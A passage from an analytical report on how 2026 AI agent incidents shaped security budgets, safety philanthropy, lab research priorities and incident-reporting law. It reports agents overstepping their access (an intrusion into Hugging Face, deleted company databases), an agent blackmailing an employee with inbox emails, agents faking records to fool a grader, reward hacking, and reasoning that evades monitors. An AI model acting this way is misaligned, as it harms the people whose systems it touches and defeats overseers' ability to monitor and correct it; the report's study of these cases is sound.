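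It is unclear how much money has followed. *CISOs Have Budget for AI Security* (Storm, Bartus and Wang), a survey of 45 security leaders for the venture investor Felicis, concluded that securing AI was the biggest single reason for rising budgets. But in September, *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026) reported signs that companies were asking security teams to protect AI without giving them more money. Its source, the CISO of GuidePoint, which sells security products and services, expected the money to come the following year. Sellers have a reason to predict higher spending, so his forecast is weaker evidence than his statement that the money has not yet come.

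The most specific evidence on products comes from Holmes's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, which reported that buyers at large companies had significantly raised planned spending on systems that monitor how employees use AI, and on AI models that find vulnerabilities. Monitoring an agent's reasoning for misconduct is a different safeguard, although a supplier could sell both kinds of monitoring under one name. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* forecast that tools for managing agents could reach 15% of security budgets by 2029, mostly for identity, governance and data.

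The companies that sell these controls readily use the agent frame. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, Alspach (2026) interviewed executives at several of them about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kristin Lowery of Optiv called rogue behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern". The executives recommended an inventory of agents, better logs, clear ownership and tighter permissions. Rocky Giglio, whose firm sells help with these measures, said the answer was "almost too simple, which is good security practice".

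The executives' argument is coherent: if even the laboratories cannot keep their agents within bounds, customers should not rely on the laboratories' safeguards and need their own controls. Describing the agents as "rogue" is here a reason to buy from a security supplier, not to fund alignment research. The executives also conceded that most businesses will never run agents under the conditions of these tests.

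### What an ordinary company can buy

An ordinary company can respond to an AI incident by buying controls, changing its supplier or using less AI. It has no budget line for alignment research. PocketOS could not have retrained Claude, no matter how convinced Crane was that the model was at fault, and donating to a research group would not have protected his database that year.

Changing supplier is the closest a company can come to paying for better behaviour from a model. If a different model halved the chance of an attempted breach in the worked example, *L* would fall to $1 million and the best amount to spend on controls would fall from $183,000 to $100,000. Spending plus the remaining expected loss would fall from about $466,000 to $300,000, so the company should be willing to pay up to $166,000 more for the better-behaved model. This assumes that every attempt comes from the agent.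 If some come from thieves or faulty scripts, the better model is worth less.

Buyers would struggle to find real figures for this calculation. Anthropic's comparison of its models in a simulated exercise did not show how often any of them would misuse a token while fixing a car rental website. Without such figures, buyers are likely to choose based on price, speed and quality of work, which they can observe.

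A laboratory would also learn little from customers' spending. When a customer leaves, the laboratory sees the lost revenue but may not know whether the customer feared rogue behaviour or found a cheaper rival. Customers may even prefer a more convenient model with less alignment training, as Anthropic's employees did with Mythos 5. Customers' subscriptions would fund alignment research only if enough customers asked for evidence of good behaviour and turned down products that lacked it.

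The laboratories' own tests suggest that customers can influence an agent's behaviour at almost no cost through the instructions they give it. Writing those instructions takes an afternoon of somebody's time and will not appear in a survey of security budgets, so spending data will understate how much companies do to influence agents' behaviour.

Some companies choose to use less AI, or at least to wait. In a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, 43% of data leaders at large British organisations said they had delayed or blocked an AI agent in the past year. The figure was 58% in the United States and 59% in France and Germany, DIGIT reported. Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* reported that 74% said they would return to human-run processes if an AI's error rate exceeded 6%. That answer was hypothetical,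 and a company that has already dismissed the people who did the work might find it hard to go back.

Other figures suggest that organisations often put deployment ahead of caution. In a study of more than 800 respondents, Economist Enterprise (2026) found that 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, and that 98% of organisations had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Rubrik, which supported the study, sells backup and recovery products, so it has a commercial interest in a high incident rate. The rate is also so high that the study probably defined "disruptive" very broadly. The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, since a company can block one agent and approve ten others.

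A company that buys better controls for its AI agents may then run many more of them, or give each one more freedom. Ofir Stein, a founder of Apono, told SecurityBrief New Zealand that companies would keep limiting their agents until they had mature controls over identity and access. Apono sells those controls, but the reasoning is plausible, because a CISO who can confine an agent to one database has less reason to forbid it. If the controls halved the risk of a serious incident per task but the company ran three times as many tasks, the expected number of serious incidents would rise by half.

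## Who pays for alignment research and who invests in AI security products

Companies that pay to use AI models don't budget for alignment research, so laboratories, philanthropists and governments provide most of its funding. AI security products have paying customers, which also attracts venture capitalists and large security companies looking for firms to buy. An account of an incident could influence any of these groups, but they make decisions on different schedules and budget differently.

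### Philanthropists

Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the wealth of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. The digest's figures for all funders add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is a much smaller funder, with $10 million in 2025 and perhaps $20 million in 2026.

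The 2026 figures are rough forecasts. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reported a running total that grew by $177 million in about six months, and the digest doubled that growth to get its 2026 forecast. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025. Its $250 million for 2026 is an estimate based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes.

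"AI safety" is also a much broader category than alignment research. Coefficient pays for training programmes, events, media and career changes as well as research. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so some of its $250 million will probably go to conventional security.

Adding recipients' figures to funders' figures would count some money twice. For example, the research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and others during 2025. According to the digest, some money also appears twice in the funders' figures, because they give to one another.

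### Laboratories

The laboratories' own spending is harder to estimate. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that the public be able to see how laboratories allocate their computing. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI used about 12%.

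*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes the cost of running models for customers, so the 6% can't be converted into dollars by applying it to the total. Neither the 6% nor the $10 billion includes safety researchers' salaries.

The 6% is more useful than a single week's figure would normally be because the week ended the day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and three days before Anthropic began searching its own records. If Anthropic measured a week in November in the same way, the comparison would show whether safety's share of computing rose after the incidents, but not whether the incidents, their description or an unrelated plan caused the rise.

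*How much of AI labs research is safety* measures the laboratories' effort by publications rather than money. It used a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications and estimated the share about safety over time. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because listing a paper in an index is different from posting on a company's front page. Publications also vary greatly in cost.

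Staff counts depend heavily on which employers they include. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out other companies with safety teams, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving out a large employer could easily change the count more than any plausible effect of framing would.

A laboratory that wants more computing power for safety has to take it from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled two sources. Taking it from customers reduces their current service, while taking it from capability research, which makes models more powerful, delays better services. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level of capability.

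Gan found that where a laboratory should get extra computing for safety work depends on how much customers would gain once the most advanced models were finished. If the gain is above a certain threshold, the laboratory should take the computing from customers. Below it, the laboratory should also take some from capability research. In the baseline calculation, safety work that used computing taken from customers and was concentrated early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk was lower. These percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from observations.

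The threshold was the same at both levels of risk. So in Gan's model, an account that made AI seem more dangerous would not by itself change where the computing should come from. The model does not include conventional security controls.

### Governments

In Britain, AISI funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI argued that alignment research had to keep pace with more capable and autonomous systems, and that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe. It described the aim as reducing "safety and security risks from misaligned AI", using the language of security even for an alignment grant.

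Britain has also announced much larger sums for security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) described a 24 October plan that included £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national "cyber shield". The wider plan included a biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in resources. Much of the £415 million is not a response to misbehaving agents.

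### Investors and security companies

The market for AI security products is much larger than philanthropic funding for AI safety, although estimates of the market's size are unreliable. In *Securing enterprise agents*, Citi announced an investment in Straiker, a company that protects AI agents, and cited a forecast that AI cybersecurity would grow 24% a year, from "$25 billion today" to $94 billion by 2030. At that rate, the growth would take a little over six years, so the $25 billion figure is probably from around 2024. Starting from $25 billion in 2026, the market would have to grow about 39% a year to reach $94 billion by 2030.

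As in the surveys of security budgets, the category can also include products that use AI to defend ordinary systems.

Cowboy Ventures (2026), a venture capital firm, listed three acquisitions of AI security companies from 2024 and 2025: Protect AI for about $650 million, Lakera for about $300 million and Prompt Security for about $250 million. The combined $1.2 billion went to the companies' owners and did not itself pay for new protection, so adding it to what customers spend on the products would be misleading.

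| Money | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Philanthropy listed in the digest | About $550 million | 2025 | Research, training, policy and other work, with some double counting |
| The same funders | About $1.8 billion | 2026, expected | As above, plus the OpenAI Foundation's wider programme |
| Anthropic's safety work | About 6% of research computing | 13–20 July 2026 | Computing only, not staff |
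| Four British security programmes | £415 million | Announced October 2026 | Public protection, including cyber defence |
| AI cybersecurity market | $25 billion | Probably around 2024 | Sales of a loosely defined group of products |
| Three AI security acquisitions | About $1.2 billion | 2024–2025 | Prices paid for whole companies |

Ordinary security spending is larger still. Jones reported that smaller companies spend about $1 million each, so a thousand of them would together spend about as much as Coefficient expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

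### How quickly a funder can respond

Philanthropic funders take anywhere from days to most of a year to award grants. Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, can pay within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, closed its main 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce recommendations between September and November. It also makes faster grants outside those rounds. Coefficient finds most of its projects through its own research rather than applications.

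Coefficient can also make a very large grant quickly. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit alignment research group. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as reported in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

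Pirate Wires dated the announcement to the week of 10 July, so the conversations had started by the end of May. OpenAI's agents reached the internet that same week, but Hugging Face did not disclose the intrusion until 16 July. The incident therefore cannot explain the grant. The PocketOS deletion came early enough to have influenced the grant, but Resolution gave other reasons. It argued that AI systems had become good enough to speed up theoretical research on alignment, that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and that more philanthropic money was becoming available.

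Resolution wrote that announcement, so Coefficient's private reasons could have been different. Still, the public case for the largest known grant of its kind was based on a future danger, and the agent and boundary frames describe only dangers that have already caused incidents.

If incidents persuaded people to fund alignment, new donors should appear, but there were few as of mid-2026. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and *AI safety funder bulletin* reported little money from people "newly converted" by AI's growing prominence. The bulletin was published too early to show the effect of most of the summer's incidents.

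The next increase in funding may depend more on share prices than on news coverage. Resolution expected large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made wealthy by Anthropic's stock market listing. An incident that frightened investors could give these donors more reason to donate while reducing the value of the holdings that would fund their donations.

Researchers could use the timing of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant round to test whether incidents affect how evaluators score proposals. Most applicants had to apply before the Hugging Face intrusion became public, but the fund's recommendations were due afterwards. Researchers could compare the scores for alignment projects and for projects on containing AI with those from earlier years. If containment scores rose after the intrusion but the quality of the proposals had not changed, the news would be a plausible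 cause. To separate the effect of the news from the effect of its wording, the fund would have to give evaluators different accounts of the same incident.

### Venture rounds and coincidences

Investors were funding agent security before the incidents of 2026. *Investors flock to agentic AI as startups pitch fixes for cybersecurity gaps* (DHInsights, September 2025) described a surge of venture funding for tools that defend against agents or are built from them. The article appeared two months after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, but companies were also installing many more agents, which would have attracted investors even without the incident.

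Venture capitalists usually want evidence that customers will buy a product, but Cowboy Ventures thought the acquisitions of 2024 and 2025 had more to do with strategic positioning than with proven demand, because most of the acquired companies had annual recurring revenue well below $10 million. It also said these companies had mostly built filters for chatbots, and that the spread of agents had changed the market within a year.

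A vivid account of an AI incident may influence investors more when a company has no sales figures yet. They have to estimate future demand, and a story about an out-of-control agent can seem like evidence of it. Investors in a mature company can look at its revenue, which is better evidence of demand.

The table sets several funding decisions beside the most recent publicised incident among those discussed here.

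| Date made public | Decision | Recent incident | Reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2026 | Over $30 million for FAR.AI, committed during 2025 | Replit's deleted database, July 2025 | Expanding safety research and training |
| 3 March 2026 | $34 million for JetStream, an AI governance company | Reports about Amazon's Kiro, February 2026 | Helping companies trust the AI they use |
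| Week of 10 July 2026 | $160 million for Resolution | PocketOS, April 2026 | Using AI to speed up alignment research |
| 24 October 2026 | £415 million for British security programmes | Claude's actions on real websites, disclosed 9 October 2026 | Protecting the public and building the technology industry |

Announcement dates are weak evidence that incidents cause funding. From February 2026 onwards, the longest gap between publicised incidents was less than three months, from PocketOS in late April to Hugging Face in mid-July. Any grant or venture round announced since February therefore came within three months of an incident, whether or not the incident influenced it. The date of the first serious conversation between funder and recipient is more useful than the date of the press release, but few funders publish it.

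### "Rogue" as a sales pitch

Like the security executives Alspach interviewed, investors use the agent frame to promote products that control access or monitor agents. *Rogue agents and shadow AI* (Bellan, 2026) opens with a story from Barmak Meftah, a partner at the cybersecurity investor Ballistic Ventures. Meftah said that when an employee tried to stop an agent from doing what it "wanted to do", the agent searched the employee's inbox, found inappropriate emails and threatened to forward them.

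The blackmail story is hard to check because readers got it second-hand from someone who invests in protection against such events. Even if it is accurate, the agent needed access to the inbox to make the threat, so narrower permissions might have prevented it. The story appeared in a TechCrunch article about investment in companies such as Witness AI. TechCrunch summarised Witness AI's business as detecting unapproved AI tools, blocking attacks and helping customers comply with rules, and called misaligned agents "just one layer" of the problem. A customer who bought the product because of the blackmail story would be buying protection mostly against other risks.

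Other investors and start-ups use arguments closer to the boundary frame. R136 Ventures' *The AI Security Problem Nobody Wants to Talk About* emphasised that agents make decisions inside a company's systems "with real authority". JetStream told Fortune (2026) that leaders were being asked to depend on systems they could not fully see, explain or control. It also cited "shadow AI", tools that employees use without permission. Unlike a rogue agent, shadow AI can be a problem even when the software does not misbehave.

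The company Goodfire studies and sells tools for understanding the inside of AI models. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) combines the two frames by comparing AI agents to "amoral students with a mostly-absent teacher". The paper opens with the Hugging Face intrusion and then presents probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect reward hacking as it happens. A laboratory could use such a probe to decide what to correct in training, and a security team could use it to stop an agent.

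Suppliers use both the agent frame and the boundary frame to sell security, so the agent frame does not lead only to funding for alignment research. How frightened readers spend their money seems to depend heavily on what they can buy. A laboratory can retrain its model, a foundation can fund researchers, and a company that rents an agent can buy a product that restricts it.

The size of the security market also matters, because a small percentage increase in security spending can be more money than a large percentage increase in philanthropy. Suppose that stories about rogue agents raised philanthropic funding for AI safety by 10% and spending on AI security products by only 1%. On the rough totals above, philanthropy would rise by $180 million and security spending by $250 million.

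Researchers could run a randomised experiment to test whether wording affects grantmakers' spending differently from security managers' spending. Participants would act as one or the other, and each would read one of the two versions of an incident. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects would require about 3,136 participants in total, four times as many as detecting a single effect of that size.

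### Anthropic's interpretability team

Some research, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside neural networks, both improves a model's behaviour and helps to contain the model. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly tried to explain fully how models work by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that the team now focused more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

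One reason was concern about monitoring. Most monitors read a model's outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI had also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to improve "white-box" monitors, which inspect a model's internal activity.

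A white-box monitor might also be harder to mislead than the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning. Lindsey says that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

Lindsey also explicitly cited incidents, including attacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic needed to find out why its models had done these things and explain the causes to the public. The two investigations Lindsey named, one into Anthropic's own tests and one into AISI's, dealt with models' behaviour. This is unusually direct evidence that incidents described as misalignment influenced what alignment researchers work on.

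The incidents were not the only cause. The team's priorities had been changing over the previous year, and a complete explanation of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change before any of the 2026 incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 1 December 2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and on which it could measure progress. The two teams changed direction a year apart and may have been responding mainly to the same technical difficulties.

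Anthropic's decision would barely show in funding totals. Someone who classifies all interpretability as alignment research would record no change, while someone who classifies white-box monitors as behaviour monitoring would record a move away from alignment. Anthropic also often groups alignment and security together, including in its August account of the incidents. Three days before Lindsey's post, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

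Within alignment research, incidents may most influence the choice between long-term and near-term work. An investigator who has to explain last month's break-in needs a tool that works now, even if a fuller theory of neural networks would prevent more harm in ten years. Anthropic could show this trade-off by publishing how many of the team's researchers and how much of its computing remain on the long-term agenda.

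## How legal definitions of an incident direct spending

Anthropic could decide for itself how much of its interpretability work should serve monitoring. Governments and insurers can limit such choices by making a company pay for particular safeguards or by making it expensive to go without them. To do this, they have to define an incident, and a statutory definition stays in force long after people have forgotten the news coverage. Companies have published very little about what such rules cost them, so for now any link between a rule and a safeguard has to be inferred from the wording of the duty.

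### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or suggests that greater harm is possible. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on policy depended partly on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Engineers and seismologists had proposals ready for earthquakes, but few such advocates worked on hurricanes.

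The Hugging Face intrusion fits most of this definition, since it was sudden and did modest harm that suggested worse was possible. It fits the timing condition less well, because OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible before the public did. An AI company often learns about an incident first, so it can prepare the first explanation. Organised groups of security suppliers and alignment researchers were also ready with proposals for both remedies, because they had been making their cases for years.

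Headlines can put an event on the agenda, but a regulator who wants to act needs a list of causes that somebody can fix. An official investigation provides that list, usually months later and with recommendations for named organisations.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They misread other instruments as showing too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

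In the first days after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, much of the news was about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor that officials feared might explode. It could not have exploded because there was too little oxygen. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, *The Need for Change*, published that October, concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures, and that the fundamental problems were "people-related problems and not equipment problems".

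Besides the operators' mistakes, the commission criticised their training, their confusing procedures, the plant's management and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake while the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned about what could happen at full power, but no warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

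American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 and have paid for it ever since. It sends teams to evaluate how plants are run, accredits training programmes, and circulates lessons from events such as the one at Davis-Besse. The NRC required better training, new emergency procedures, and an engineer on every shift to advise the operators. Utilities gradually built simulators of their own control rooms.

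All this matches the commission's diagnosis, but the diagnosis was not the only cause. The commission's recommendation described INPO as "recently created", so the utilities had begun to act before they read the report. The NRC also ordered new equipment, including instruments that showed a relief valve's actual position. When an indicator light misleads an operator, the problem involves both people and equipment, just as the PocketOS deletion had two causes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the plant was too complex for its operators to prevent every such accident. If he was right, money for training would have limited value.

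The case suggests that the official account of Three Mile Island gave regulators and utilities reasons to keep paying for training and management for decades, which the story of the hydrogen bubble could not have done. AI has no equivalent of the Kemeny Commission, so companies write the most detailed accounts of their own incidents. Lawmakers have instead tried to define in advance which incidents companies must report to a government.

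### The European and Californian definitions

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The definition depends on the result, so it applies whether the system misbehaved or somebody gave it too much access. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful models. In the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, its definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses that describe causes as well as results.

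| Clause | What it describes | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU: an incident or malfunction of an AI system | Any cause | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment |
| California: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Access to the model | Death or bodily injury |
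| California: a catastrophic risk that materialises | Help with making weapons; an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; or a model that evades control | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| California: loss of control of a model | Conduct | Death or bodily injury |
| California: a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Conduct | No harm, but evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception |

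California's definition of an incident covers a model's conduct more fully than access. Its one clause on unauthorised access applies only to people or programs that obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It has no clause on an agent's excessive access to other systems, and the PocketOS deletion would fall far below its thresholds for harm. The deletion would probably not have been reportable under Article 73 of the EU AI Act either, because that article applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and a coding agent is not normally classed as high-risk.

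Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems.

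Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, protect them against attack, and report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, which covers both a person stealing a model and a model copying itself.

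California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to AGORA's summary, *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must also assess catastrophic risks and publish a framework for managing them, with civil penalties for violations. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight.

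The EU and California laws are both likely to make companies spend money on logs, investigators and legal staff, since companies cannot report or explain an incident without records. The EU's rule against altering evidence gives them another reason to keep copies of the system and its settings. California's law should also increase spending on securing model weights and monitoring model behaviour. Neither law directly requires alignment research, although a company told to correct a fault in its model's behaviour might have to pay for some.

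California's deception clause could also discourage monitoring, because a company that never looks for deception has none to report. The law also requires a framework and risk assessments, which partly offset this incentive.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI might have had no duty to report the intrusion under California law or the identical definitions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Three of the clauses in these definitions require harm that did not occur. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments had limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

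Only the deception clause remained. Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion arguably met the clause's condition about testing, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and least sure that the intrusion showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the damage was limited.

They wrote in July, before METR published its findings. METR's evidence of faked records makes deception easier to argue, but a court would have to decide whether fooling an automated grader counts as deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls.

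Under this clause, a company's choice of words could have legal consequences. A company that writes "the agents concealed their actions from us" comes close to admitting that it must report the incident, which it would avoid by writing "the test environment was badly configured." A lawyer might therefore prefer the boundary frame even if the engineers think the agents misbehaved. Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI, which published a detailed account of misalignment. A definition based on harm, like the EU's, gives a company less reason to choose a description for its legal effect.

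The reports may also contain too little information to guide spending. Arnold and Llerena noted that state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. A legislator deciding whether to pay for stronger sandboxes or better training would need answers to the questions Arnold and Llerena listed, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the prompts created, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before.

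### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act without a new definition of an AI incident. Brinsa reported that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do. He also suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests lead to hacks.

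Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. That doesn't describe the Hugging Face intrusion or the PocketOS deletion, where agents broke their instructions. But a company can be responsible for a result it did not request, and the FTC has long acted against firms that failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data. The agency could accept that an agent disobeyed and still ask why the company had not prepared for that.

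Hacking law is harder to apply to AI agents. At a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that the main federal hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If the agent chose the target, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone intended the access. Framing the incident as the agent's act could therefore help a company in court, whatever its effect on the company's reputation. By contrast, the FTC does not have to prove intent to show that a practice is unfair or deceptive.

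*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC had opened its investigation earlier in the year. An official quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* said Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before the Hugging Face intrusion, which made the matter more urgent. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

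The immediate costs are legal work and recovering old records. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Past FTC settlements over data security have often required a company to maintain a security programme and pay for outside assessments for up to 20 years. Under a similar settlement, an AI developer would mostly pay for conventional controls, logging and audits. It might also fund alignment research to reduce the risk of another investigation, but a list of permissions would be easier to show an investigator than evidence that its model is aligned.

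Ferguson's record suggests limits to this pressure. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he did not think a company should be liable just because its product could be misused. The agency set the order aside in December 2025. The same reasoning might protect a laboratory when a customer connects the laboratory's model to a live database, and leave the customer to pay for the controls.

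### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after Ferguson spoke, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though officials later listed xAI as SpaceX. Amazon, whose Kiro agent featured in the outage reports, is not among them.

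The accord combines the two frames in its first commitment. According to the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, companies must "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The other commitments require an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee both.

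The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aims to have held a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

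These dates make the accord the clearest case of a government document directing money towards particular safeguards, because companies have to pay for an auditor and a team. The money will probably go to behaviour monitoring, conventional controls and the firms that check them. The accord mentions "alignment" as something to monitor, so a company could comply fully without starting any new research into how to improve it.

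The auditors' task may also favour controls that are easy to verify. They are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and the companies set their own minimum standards. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a sandbox has no internet connection, but would need many test runs to estimate how often a model tries to escape. The accord allows for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so a company could hire a group like METR to do those runs. The FTC is investigating METR, however, and the investigation might make other evaluators more cautious about such work.

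The accord is voluntary, but a company that publicly promises an audit and does not carry it out could be charged with deception, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to watch for this. Some of the spending may not be new, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already hired outside investigators and expanded their monitoring during the summer.

### Proposals for confidential reporting

The warning from Davis-Besse would have been most useful before anyone was in danger, and several proposals would collect similar warnings about AI. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected events and safety or security failures even when no harm results. A company could send a short notice first and a full account later, and laws could let it anonymise and combine its reports so that it isn't punished for finding a problem. They also want government to share the lessons with vulnerable companies.

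A Bloomberg editorial, republished by Advisor Perspectives as *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, proposed that Congress consider confidential reporting of serious agent incidents, modelled on cybersecurity rules. It also called for outside audits of laboratories' security and test environments, clearer liability, and legal protection for responsible researchers. Although "Rogue AI" in the title uses the agent frame, the editorial blamed "human failures all around". Its remedies followed that diagnosis, and it recommended no alignment research.

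*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stronger system, modelled on American rules for other security-critical industries. Developers would prepare a "national security case" before deploying an advanced model and report incidents to a government agency, which would then help amend their security and safety procedures. This last power would affect spending most, because the agency could order changes as well as receive reports.

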